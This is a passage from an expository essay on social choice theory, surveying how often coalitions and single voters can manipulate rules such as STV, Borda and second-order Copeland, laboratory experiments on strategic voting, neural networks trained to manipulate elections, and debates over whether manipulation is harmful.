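*Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008) extended these results to a much larger class of voting rules. Under a generalized scoring rule, each ballot adds to a list of totals, and the winner depends only on the order of those totals from highest to lowest. The totals need not belong to individual candidates.

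Second-order Copeland fits this definition. Each ordered pair of candidates has its own total, and each ballot adds 1 to the total for (a, b) if it ranks a above b. Comparing the totals for (a, b) and (b, a) decides the contest between a and b. In the seven-voter election, these totals are 4 and 3, so a beats b. The contest results determine the Copeland scores and then the second-order scores, and a fixed order can break any remaining ties. This argument covers both versions of the rule.

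Xia and Conitzer proved that in an election with n voters, a coalition of order nᵖ, with p below ½, can manipulate with probability at most of order n^(p − ½). For coalitions of about n^¼ voters, such as ten among 10,000, the probability falls at least as fast as 1/n^¼. Slinko had obtained the same rate for many scoring rules under impartial culture in *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?* When p is above ½, the probability tends to 1, again under assumptions about the distribution of votes.

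That left open the case of coalitions of size c√n, for a constant c. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved that under any generalized scoring rule the limiting probability of success rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c grows. They assume that every candidate keeps at least some fixed chance of winning however large the electorate becomes, which excludes elections with a clear favourite. The table above shows such a rise for a single contest. Walsh had already seen this smoothness in his experiments on STV, and Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz take it as a sign that manipulation is tractable in practice.

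Under the same assumption, large coalitions are powerful whenever the rule treats voters alike, even if it is not a generalized scoring rule. But treating voters alike does not guarantee that small coalitions are weak. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz describe a rule that numbers the m candidates, adds up the numbers of all the voters' first choices, divides by m and elects the candidate whose number matches the remainder. Nobody would use this rule, but under it any single voter can elect any candidate.

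All of these theorems keep the number of candidates fixed, which limits what they imply about computation. With a fixed number of candidates, one manipulator can try every ballot in polynomial time. In the 1989 proof, the number of candidates grows with the number of voters and is always close to the square root of the number of voters, so the theorems do not cover those elections.

### Random lies

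Other work considers a single manipulator and any number of candidates. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that a reasonable rule has at least one manipulable profile. Friedgut, Kalai, Keller and Nisan conjectured that, under impartial culture, the share of manipulable profiles is exponentially small only if the rule is close to one that nobody can manipulate, and that a randomly chosen lie has a fair chance of working.

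*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that, with three candidates, the share of random elections that can be manipulated is at least a constant times ε⁶/n, where n is the number of voters and ε measures how far the rule is from every non-manipulable one. This has no consequences for computation because a voter has only six possible ballots to try. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel then proved a version for four or more candidates, but only for neutral rules, so it does not cover second-order Copeland if a fixed order breaks the remaining ties.

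Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that restriction. Their theorem concerns any rule that names a single winner from n ≥ 1 ballots ranking m ≥ 3 candidates. Two kinds of rule count as non-manipulable:

- One fixed voter chooses the winner from a fixed set of candidates, which may be all of them or only some.
- Only two candidates can ever win, and moving one of them up on a ballot never makes that candidate lose to the other.

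Suppose that turning the given rule into one of these would mean changing the winner in at least a fraction ε of all profiles. Then the probability that a uniformly random profile is manipulable by some voter is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶).

The bound still holds if the voter may rearrange at most four candidates, who must be next to each other on the honest ballot. An attempt that picks a profile, a voter and four neighbouring places on that voter's ballot at random, then randomly shuffles the candidates in those places, succeeds with probability at least ε¹⁵ / (10⁴¹ n⁶⁸ m¹⁶⁷).

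The proof treats profiles as points in a network and joins two of them if they differ in one voter's ballot. Each candidate's region consists of the profiles in which that candidate wins. A manipulation moves from one region to another, so the proof must show that many profiles on the borders are manipulable. The search focuses on places where three regions meet.

A voter can look for a successful manipulation by trying random lies. Suppose that in some profile each random lie works with probability s. A voter who tries 3/s of them has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works, since (1 − s)^(3/s) is about 5 per cent when s is small. Each attempt only requires changing the ballot and running the rule again, so the search takes polynomial time if 1/s is at most a polynomial in n and m.

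A voter can test every shuffle of four neighbouring candidates instead of relying on luck. A ballot with 20 candidates has 17 groups of four neighbouring places, and each group allows 23 new orders, so there are at most 391 ballots to test.

The theorem gives an average over all profiles, so a small share of easy profiles would be enough to satisfy it. The search could therefore still fail in most profiles where a manipulation exists. Even if a rule were manipulable in half of all profiles, the 391 tests might find the manipulation in only a tiny fraction of those. In the elections from the 1989 proof, for example, the manipulator may have to reverse many pairs of literals at once, which a shuffle of four candidates can rarely do.

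The guaranteed share can also be extremely small. With ten candidates, 10,000 voters and ε = 0.1, the first bound is 10⁻⁴⁸⁸. A computer that drew a billion random profiles every second since the Big Bang would have drawn fewer than 10²⁷. With only ten voters, the bound is 10⁻²⁸⁷, but there are only about 4 × 10⁶⁵ profiles, so it guarantees less than the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which guarantees at least one manipulable profile. For ten candidates and ε = 0.1, the new theorem is stronger only from about fifty voters.

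Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them. The true shares are surely far larger. Their result shows that no reasonable rule can make manipulable profiles exponentially rare under impartial culture, whatever the number of voters and candidates. But the lower bound is an inverse polynomial so small that a voter cannot use it to judge whether searching for a manipulation is worthwhile.

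Xia and Conitzer's theorem applies to single voters because one voter is a coalition of constant size. It implies that, for a fixed number of candidates, the chance that a particular voter can change the result of a random election under second-order Copeland is at most of order 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. In a large election, most voters would therefore have no way to manipulate the result, however much computing power they had.

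### Electorates with opinions

Faliszewski and Procaccia accept that the random-lie theorems rule out voting rules that are usually hard to manipulate under impartial culture, but they consider the question still open because, they argue, votes in most real settings have a structure that is far from random. They overstate what the theorems show, since most manipulable profiles could be hard even if an inverse-polynomial share of profiles are easy. They are right about the structure of real votes, which affects the two halves of the coalition results differently.

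Small coalitions have little power under fairly mild assumptions. Procaccia and Rosenschein's theorem about them allows every voter to have different preferences and does not require a close race. The theorems showing that large coalitions are powerful assume that the electorate is evenly divided on average, which real electorates seldom are.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because voters follow the same news and belong to the same parties. But this dependence tends to make close contests rarer still. Suppose that a shared influence first sets the probability of preferring a to b anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent, with all values equally likely, and that 10,000 voters then choose independently. The margin ranges up to about 1,000 votes in either direction. A coalition of 100 can decide the contest about 10 per cent of the time and a single voter about 0.1 per cent,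 compared with 68 and 0.8 per cent without the shared influence.

Real opinions protect elections mainly by removing opportunities for manipulation. They do not make a manipulation harder to compute when one exists.

In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a random model by asking how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would help that voter at least as much as the best lie. In the seven-voter election, one is enough, because another abcd ballot turns d's victories over a and b into draws and elects a, the voter's favourite.

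Their measure is the number of copies of an honest vote needed to match one lie in the worst case. For Borda with m candidates it is m − 2, regardless of the number of voters. For any neutral rule that depends only on who wins each pairwise contest, it is at least n − 2, where n is the number of voters. This would include second-order Copeland, provided that the final tie-break does not favour particular candidates. With ten candidates and 10,000 voters, a lie can be worth eight honest votes under Borda and at least 9,998 under the other rules. By this measure, a liar has much less to gain under Borda, which the greedy algorithm manipulates easily, than under a rule that is NP-complete to manipulate. These figures describe the worst elections and do not show how often they occur.

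### Coalitions of any size

Most of the results so far limit the number of manipulators. Lirong Xia (2023) studied coalitions with a fixed maximum size B and found that the probability of successful manipulation essentially falls like B/√n, where n is the number of voters. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) remove the limit in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*. They count a profile as manipulable if a group of voters of any size could change their ballots to elect someone they all prefer to the winner under honest voting. They assume impartial culture and let the number of voters grow without bound.

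Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush showed in 1996 that, under this definition, the probability tends to 1, the worst possible value, for maximin and for every scoring rule except veto. STV does better. Plurality with a runoff does better only with three candidates, when it is the same rule as STV.

| Candidates | STV | Plurality with a runoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.347 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 1 |
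| 6 | 0.622 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.880 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.962 | 1 |

The probability for STV stays below 1 for any fixed number of candidates, although it approaches 1 as that number grows.

An example with four candidates and 12,000 voters shows how a coalition can manipulate the runoff. Suppose the ballots are spread almost evenly over all the rankings and c narrowly wins. The roughly 6,000 voters who prefer a to c agree that 4,200 of them will put a first and the other 1,800 will put b first. Once the remaining voters' honest ballots are added, a has 4,200 first places, b has 3,300, c has 3,000 and d has 1,500. So c misses the runoff, and a beats b by about 6,200 to 5,800. The coalition has to give b enough votes to keep c out, but not so many that b beats a. With three candidates no division of the coalition achieves both, but with four or more some division always does.

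STV cannot be manipulated when some candidate c is what François Durand calls a super Condorcet winner. Such a candidate has more than an average share of the first places in every group of candidates that includes c, once the others are removed from the ballots. For c to lose, c must be eliminated from a group that includes the eventual winner, x. Every manipulator prefers x to c, so none of them would sincerely rank c first in that group, and changing their votes cannot reduce c's share. That share stays above average, so c cannot be last. De Panafieu and colleagues proved that under impartial culture STV can almost always be manipulated when there is no super Condorcet winner, so the figures for STV are the probabilities that no such candidate exists.

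They did not analyse second-order Copeland, but the same example shows that it can be manipulated. Let c again be the narrow winner, and let all 6,000 voters who prefer a to c cast the ballot abdc. Then a beats b and d by about 8,000 votes to 4,000, b and d beat c by the same margin, and b beats d by about 9,000 to 3,000. The manipulators already ranked a above c, so their new ballots do not change that contest. If a beats c, a is the Condorcet winner. If c beats a, then a and b have two wins each, c and d have one each, and a wins the tie-break 3 to 2. Under the stand-alone version, a also has the highest score.

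The same plan works with more candidates. The coalition ranks a first, c last and the others in an agreed order, and a again wins, either outright or on the second-order score. Nearly all large random profiles are close enough to an even spread for this, so the limit for second-order Copeland is 1 with four or more candidates. The coalition's members only have to agree on one ballot and need no search, so the rule's NP-completeness does not hinder them.

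Half an electorate could hardly organise such a plan in secret, and c's supporters might respond with one of their own. De Panafieu and colleagues accept that coordination on this scale may be unrealistic. They suggest treating the probability as a measure of regret, or how often a group of voters would discover after an honest election that they could have had a result they all preferred.

De Panafieu and colleagues also note that impartial culture is widely regarded as a worst case, and the choice of model can change the figures greatly. For three candidates, Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* gives limits of 7/24 for plurality, 3/16 for Copeland and about ½ for Borda. Its model treats every set of totals for the six rankings as equally likely, so lopsided electorates are common. Under impartial culture, the limits for plurality and Borda are both 1.

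Studies of real ballots agree with the theory about STV. De Panafieu and colleagues cite several, going back to an analysis of five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, in which STV was among the rules that coalitions could manipulate least often. In real data, too, profiles that resist manipulation without a super Condorcet winner seem to be rare. STV is also NP-complete to manipulate, but its manipulation rates are low because no manipulation can succeed when a super Condorcet winner exists, regardless of computing power.

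## Whether difficulty deters real voters, and whom it would protect

Campaigners for the single transferable vote (STV) often say that it frees people to rank candidates honestly. *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?* (Dellis and Kröger, 2024) quotes a British campaign group, the Electoral Reform Society, promising "no more tactical voting". The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules this out in principle. The promise could still hold in practice if voters find the tactics too difficult and respond by voting honestly, but experiments suggest that the first condition is much closer to being true than the second.

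### Five candidates on a line

*Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009) reports on 23 sessions with 734 students in Lille, Montreal and Paris. In most sessions, 21 voters chose among five candidates, A to E, who stood at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each voter also had a position on the line and earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars, minus one for each unit between that position and the winner's. A voter at 11 earned 19 if C won and 10 if A won.

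Each group held four elections in a row under plurality and four under two-round voting, and saw the results after each one. The table gives the percentage of votes that four simple theories predicted correctly. A "strategic" voter maximises expected earnings, correctly foresees how the others will vote, and allows for a small chance that one of them makes a mistake. Each percentage covers only the cases in which the theory predicts a single vote.

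| Theory | Plurality, first election | Plurality, fourth | Two rounds, first election | Two rounds, fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 69% | 45% | 74% | 55% |
| Strategic | 54% | 87% | 54% | 63% |
| Favourite among the top two | 50% | 80% | 43% | 67% |
| Favourite among the top three | 68% | 67% | 64% | 76% |

Strategic voting is simple under plurality, where it nearly always means choosing the better of the two front-runners, and most of the students soon learned to do it. It was harder under two-round voting. For example, a voter at position 7 earned 19 if B won, 17 if C won and 13 if D won. C would beat either of the others in the second round, while B and D would be evenly matched, so a second round between them was worth 16 to this voter on average. The voter should therefore have helped C into the second round, but about 80 per cent of the voters in this situation voted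 for their favourite.

Some groups also tried approval voting, in which voters may approve as many candidates as they like. The best strategy is again simple. The voter approves every candidate they prefer to the leader, and also approves the leader if they prefer the leader to the runner-up. This strategy correctly predicted 87 per cent of the students' decisions.

Only four groups used STV. Their ballots put 91 per cent of candidate pairs in the honest order, and Blais and colleagues concluded that people vote sincerely when strategy is too complicated. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ranking of five candidates contains ten pairs. If every voter had reversed one pair, no ballot would have been honest, yet 90 per cent of the pairs would still have been in the honest order. The experimenters also did not work out the best strategic ballots for STV, so they could not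 tell whether anyone had missed an opportunity to gain by voting strategically. De Panafieu and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence that STV's computational burden can deter strategic voting.

Many of these voters may have had no way to gain by voting strategically. C was the Condorcet winner but never won under STV. If everyone votes honestly, A's four supporters move to B when A is eliminated, and E's four move to D when E is eliminated. B and D then have at least eight votes each, and C has at most five. A single voter who preferred C to the likely winner could not close that gap.

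### Voters who can see the other ballots

In Dellis and Kröger's experiment, each of the 104 participants voted alongside three computerised voters after seeing their ballots, so nobody had to guess how others would vote. There were three candidates, worth $40, $30 and $20 to the participant, and sometimes a fourth worth $10. The computerised ballots came in six combinations, all chosen so that the participant's vote could affect the result. Everybody faced each combination twice under STV and twice under the Borda count, after passing a test on how the rule worked.

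The table gives the results of the first attempts. The categories overlap, because an honest ballot, for example, was sometimes also the best one.

| Ballot | STV | Borda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Honest | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Honest except that the top two are swapped | 38.5% | 28.0% |
| Closest to the computerised ballots | 23.4% | 22.4% |

Participants found a best ballot less often under STV than under Borda, even though STV often had more than one. A ballot filled in at random would have been a best ballot about 19 per cent of the time under STV and 12 per cent under Borda. Many of the successes under STV were probably luck, because participants cast the same ballots 34.4 per cent of the time in elections where those ballots were not the best choice, compared with 20.4 per cent under Borda.

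STV obstructed strategic voting, but it did not make people vote honestly. Only 43 per cent of the STV ballots were honest, optimal or both. Voters most often responded by ranking their second choice above their first, as supporters of a candidate with no chance of winning might sensibly do under plurality.

This habit could cost participants money. In one election, the participant's true ranking was abc and the computerised voters cast bac, cab and cab. The honest ballot gives c two first places and a and b one each, so a random draw decides whether a or b is eliminated. The survivor then ties with c, and a second draw picks the winner. Candidate a therefore wins a quarter of the time, b a quarter and c half, which is worth $27.50 on average. Swapping a and b on the ballot eliminates a and leaves an even draw between b and c, worth $25 on average. Voting honestly was the best choice in this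 election under both rules. Under Borda 55 per cent of the participants did so, but under STV only 22 per cent did, and 36 per cent swapped a and b.

Practice helped less under STV as well. Participants changed their ballots between the two attempts 47 per cent of the time under STV and 26 per cent under Borda. But the share of best ballots rose significantly only under Borda, from 49.2 to 53.5 per cent. On the second attempt, participants would have earned slightly more under STV if they had cast the ballots they chose under Borda.

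### Computation, information or motive

This difficulty has little to do with NP-completeness, which describes how the work grows as the number of candidates increases. People can have trouble with only three candidates. Four candidates allow 24 rankings, which a computer could have compared instantly, but the participants had to follow the eliminations in their heads, with a lottery at each tie. The two who found a best ballot on every first attempt took an average of 170 seconds under STV and 81 under Borda. Many of the students in the earlier experiment also failed to work out their best vote under two-round voting, although each had only five possible votes.

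In 1988, Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson studied committees that vote on a series of proposals, and made the strategic calculation harder by lengthening the series. According to Blais and colleagues, Herzberg and Wilson found little evidence that longer series reduced strategic voting. It seemed to be most common at intermediate lengths.

Lack of information can stop voters from manipulating an election even if they could easily do the calculation. In *Voting games and computational complexity*, Harrison and McDaniel (2008) tested a manipulable rule that goes back to Condorcet. They concluded that it gave people no practical reason to lie if preferences were diverse enough to be hard for other voters to work out. In Borda experiments by Sebastian Kube and Clemens Puppe, people tended to vote strategically when they knew how the others had voted.

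Voters may also have nothing to gain. Blais and colleagues calculated that in the two-round elections, all five possible votes were equally good for the voter 70 per cent of the time, even allowing for one mistake by somebody else, compared with 26 per cent under plurality. In a large public election, a single vote hardly ever changes the winner. Blais has also suggested that many real voters have one clear favourite and care little about the order of the rest, so they have little reason to think strategically. The experimenters paid people to care about every candidate, which may be one reason dishonest voting was more common in the laboratory than surveys suggest it is among the public.

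The 1989 proposal to use a rule that is NP-complete to manipulate adds no protection if voters stay honest because they cannot see the other ballots or have no influence. It does help if the count is too complicated for them to follow, but only until somebody gives them a program that does the calculation.

### Neural networks with limited information

Holliday et al. gave the job to programs and withheld most of the information. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, in 26 sizes, to manipulate eight voting rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs suit the examples. Each network received the value of every candidate to one voter, together with one of six kinds of information about the election:

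- the number of first places each candidate has;
- the order of the candidates by first places;
- the winner of each pairwise contest;
- the margin of each pairwise contest;
- the order of those margins from smallest to largest;
- the candidate or candidates who would win if everyone voted honestly.

The network then assigned a probability to every possible ranking and cast the most probable one. The researchers measured how much the voter gained on average compared with an honest ballot, as a share of the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates. If the candidates are worth 1, 0.6 and 0 to the voter, a ballot that changes the winner from the worst candidate to the middle one scores 0.6. A ballot that elects a worse candidate than the honest ballot would have has a negative score.

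Borda was highly manipulable even by networks given only the winner of each pairwise contest. STV was quite resistant. Networks given only the winner under honest voting achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the gain available to an ideal manipulator who saw every ballot. With the same information, their average gain was negative or barely positive under Minimax and Split Cycle, the two least manipulable rules overall.

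Minimax is another name for maximin, which a voter can manipulate in polynomial time with the 1989 greedy algorithm. Split Cycle discards the narrowest victory in each cycle of pairwise victories, and any candidate with no defeats left is a winner.

| Rule | One manipulator who sees every ballot | Networks with limited information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda | polynomial time | large gains |
| Minimax | polynomial time | among the smallest gains |
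| STV | NP-complete | small gains |
| Nanson | NP-complete | gains in two of the three kinds of random election |

Complexity class does not predict these results well. Borda and Minimax are equally easy to manipulate in the 1989 sense, yet their results were at opposite extremes, and networks learned to manipulate Nanson's rule profitably even though doing so is NP-complete.

STV and Minimax also resisted manipulation for different reasons. The ideal manipulator had more to gain under STV than under Minimax, but with limited information the networks could rarely work out how to get it. When they knew the results of the pairwise contests, they came closer to the ideal manipulator's performance under Minimax than under STV, but there was less to gain. A better-informed manipulator would therefore be a bigger threat to STV than to Minimax.

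The researchers generated elections in three ways, and the networks gained most from manipulation when voters valued the candidates independently and at random. When voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map and voters preferred candidates near them, even the best networks could not profit by manipulating Minimax, Nanson's rule or Split Cycle. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, because an even number of voters allows ties between pairs of candidates.

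Six candidates can be ranked in only 720 ways, so a manipulator who knew the other ballots could try every ranking. The experiment therefore measures how well ignorance of those ballots protects an election more than how well computational difficulty does. Because these networks need a separate output for every ranking, the experiment also cannot show what happens in elections with many candidates, where NP-completeness might begin to matter. Second-order Copeland was not one of the eight rules tested.

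### Whether manipulation does any harm

A barrier to manipulation is worth having only if manipulation is bad. Conitzer and Walsh give four reasons why it can be. A candidate whom most people like may lose because everyone expects that candidate to lose, even if everyone knows the candidate is popular but doubts that others know. The result then doesn't show how much support the candidate had, which makes it harder to identify good candidates next time. Well-informed voters cast more effective ballots than others. And the effort people put into outwitting one another is wasted, even if they are all equally good at it.

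Faliszewski and Procaccia illustrate the first danger with a Borda election among three options, B, L and U. The option ranked first on a ballot gets two points, and the option ranked second gets one. Of the 209 voters, 104 have the true ranking L, B, U; 98 have B, L, U; and 7 have U, B, L.

| How people vote | B | L | U | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone honestly | 307 | 306 | 14 | B |
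| Two L supporters put B last | 305 | 306 | 16 | L |
| All L supporters put B last | 203 | 306 | 118 | L |
| B supporters also put L last | 203 | 208 | 216 | U |

Two manipulators are enough to get L elected. When both large groups try the same manipulation, they elect the option that 202 of the 209 voters like least, and nobody needs to do any difficult computation to bring this about.

Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, argue that supporters of democracy should not worry about manipulation, and first answer the charge that it is dishonest. In the American election of 2000, some people who liked Ralph Nader best voted for Al Gore because Nader could not win and they preferred Gore to the other realistic alternatives. Dowding and van Hees call this sincere manipulation, since these voters wanted to elect the candidate they voted for, and compare it to buying beer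 when one cannot afford champagne. Insincere manipulation means voting for one candidate in order to help another. They show that plurality allows only the sincere kind.

Extending this distinction to ranked ballots counts against second-order Copeland. In the 1989 proof, the manipulator gets c elected by reordering candidates who cannot win and whom the manipulator does not want elected. Someone who objects to insincere manipulation could reasonably prefer plurality, where manipulation is easy to compute but consists of voting for an acceptable candidate with a better chance.

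The second charge is that manipulation makes elections opaque. Dowding and van Hees trace it to Mark Satterthwaite's doctoral thesis, where he objected that strategic voting favours some voters over others, wastes effort, conceals what voters and their representatives want, and makes results partly random. They accept that these problems can occur but blame unequal information and understanding, not manipulation itself. In their view, the chance to vote strategically encourages people to learn how the procedure works and what others want, and to take part in politics.

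That is a good answer to the complaint about wasted effort, since some of the effort may make people better citizens. It is less convincing about the Borda disaster, in which people can understand the rule perfectly and still elect the option nearly everyone likes least. It also gives little support to computational barriers, because if unequal understanding is the real problem, a rule that only experts can exploit may make it worse.

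### People with computers and people without

Dellis and Kröger cite evidence that wealthy people are already better at voting strategically. Among their own participants, stronger numerical skills helped people find the best ballot under Borda. Under STV, a difficult rule, those skills didn't help, and people with a graduate degree had the advantage instead.

Faliszewski and Procaccia point out that when the voters are software agents, for example programs voting on the next step of a shared plan, they can spend as much time and computing power as they need analysing the election, and they have no moral obligation to be honest. Holliday et al. suggest that a neural network might also help a human voter manipulate an election under limited information.

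One reply is that a truly hard problem would stop everybody. Suppose a manipulator under second-order Copeland has to check every pattern of results among the near-tied pairs. A patient person might check eight patterns by hand, which covers three pairs. A computer that checks a billion patterns can handle about 30 pairs, and an organisation with a million such computers can handle about 50. With 60 pairs, all three would fail, and even enormous wealth would help a manipulator little.

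Most elections are much smaller than this. Under impartial culture, a manipulator facing 100 other voters and ten candidates can expect about four near-tied pairs, which is already awkward to work through by hand but trivial for a computer. In elections this small, the rule's difficulty hinders only people who lack suitable software.

An organised group also needs to solve the problem only once for all its members. In some countries, parties recommend a complete ranking to their supporters, and Blais and colleagues note that this relieves voters of thinking about strategy. A party could recommend a strategic ranking just as easily. It is also more likely than an individual to have the polling data the calculation requires.

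The laboratory evidence on equality is more favourable to difficult rules. Dellis and Kröger found that participants' earnings were more equal under STV, with a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone earns the same) of 0.04, against 0.11 under Borda. But average earnings were lower under STV, at $23.21 against $28.33. About half of that difference came from participants' choice of ballots, and the rest from how the two rules count the same ballots. Nobody had a computer program to help, so the experiment shows the effect of a difficult rule when everyone works unaided.

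Giving everyone the same software would remove that inequality, but it would also remove the barrier to manipulation in any election small enough for the software to solve. It would not prevent the damage that voters can do when they all manipulate at once.

### Rules that voters can follow

When Bartholdi and colleagues asked for a rule that was "easy to use", they meant that a computer could find the winner quickly. Voters may also want to know how the count works and what difference it makes if they rank one candidate above another.

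Voters seem to understand STV reasonably well. Dellis and Kröger cite surveys in American jurisdictions that use it, in which relatively few voters said it was confusing. Their own participants all passed a test on the rule before voting, but most still could not find the best ballot. A rule can therefore be easy to explain and hard to exploit, as its defenders would hope.

The difficulty also affects honest voters. Under second-order Copeland, an honest voter may help defeat their favourite by ranking two hopeless candidates in the order they really prefer. The organisers can publish every pairwise result and score so that anyone can check the totals afterwards, but the voter would have had no practical way to see beforehand that ranking those two candidates would affect the outcome.

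This also weakens the argument that manipulation encourages people to learn about elections, because they can learn only if they can see how their choices affect the result. In the laboratory, people who could see every other ballot and the result of their own vote improved under Borda, but under STV they mostly changed their ballots without earning more.
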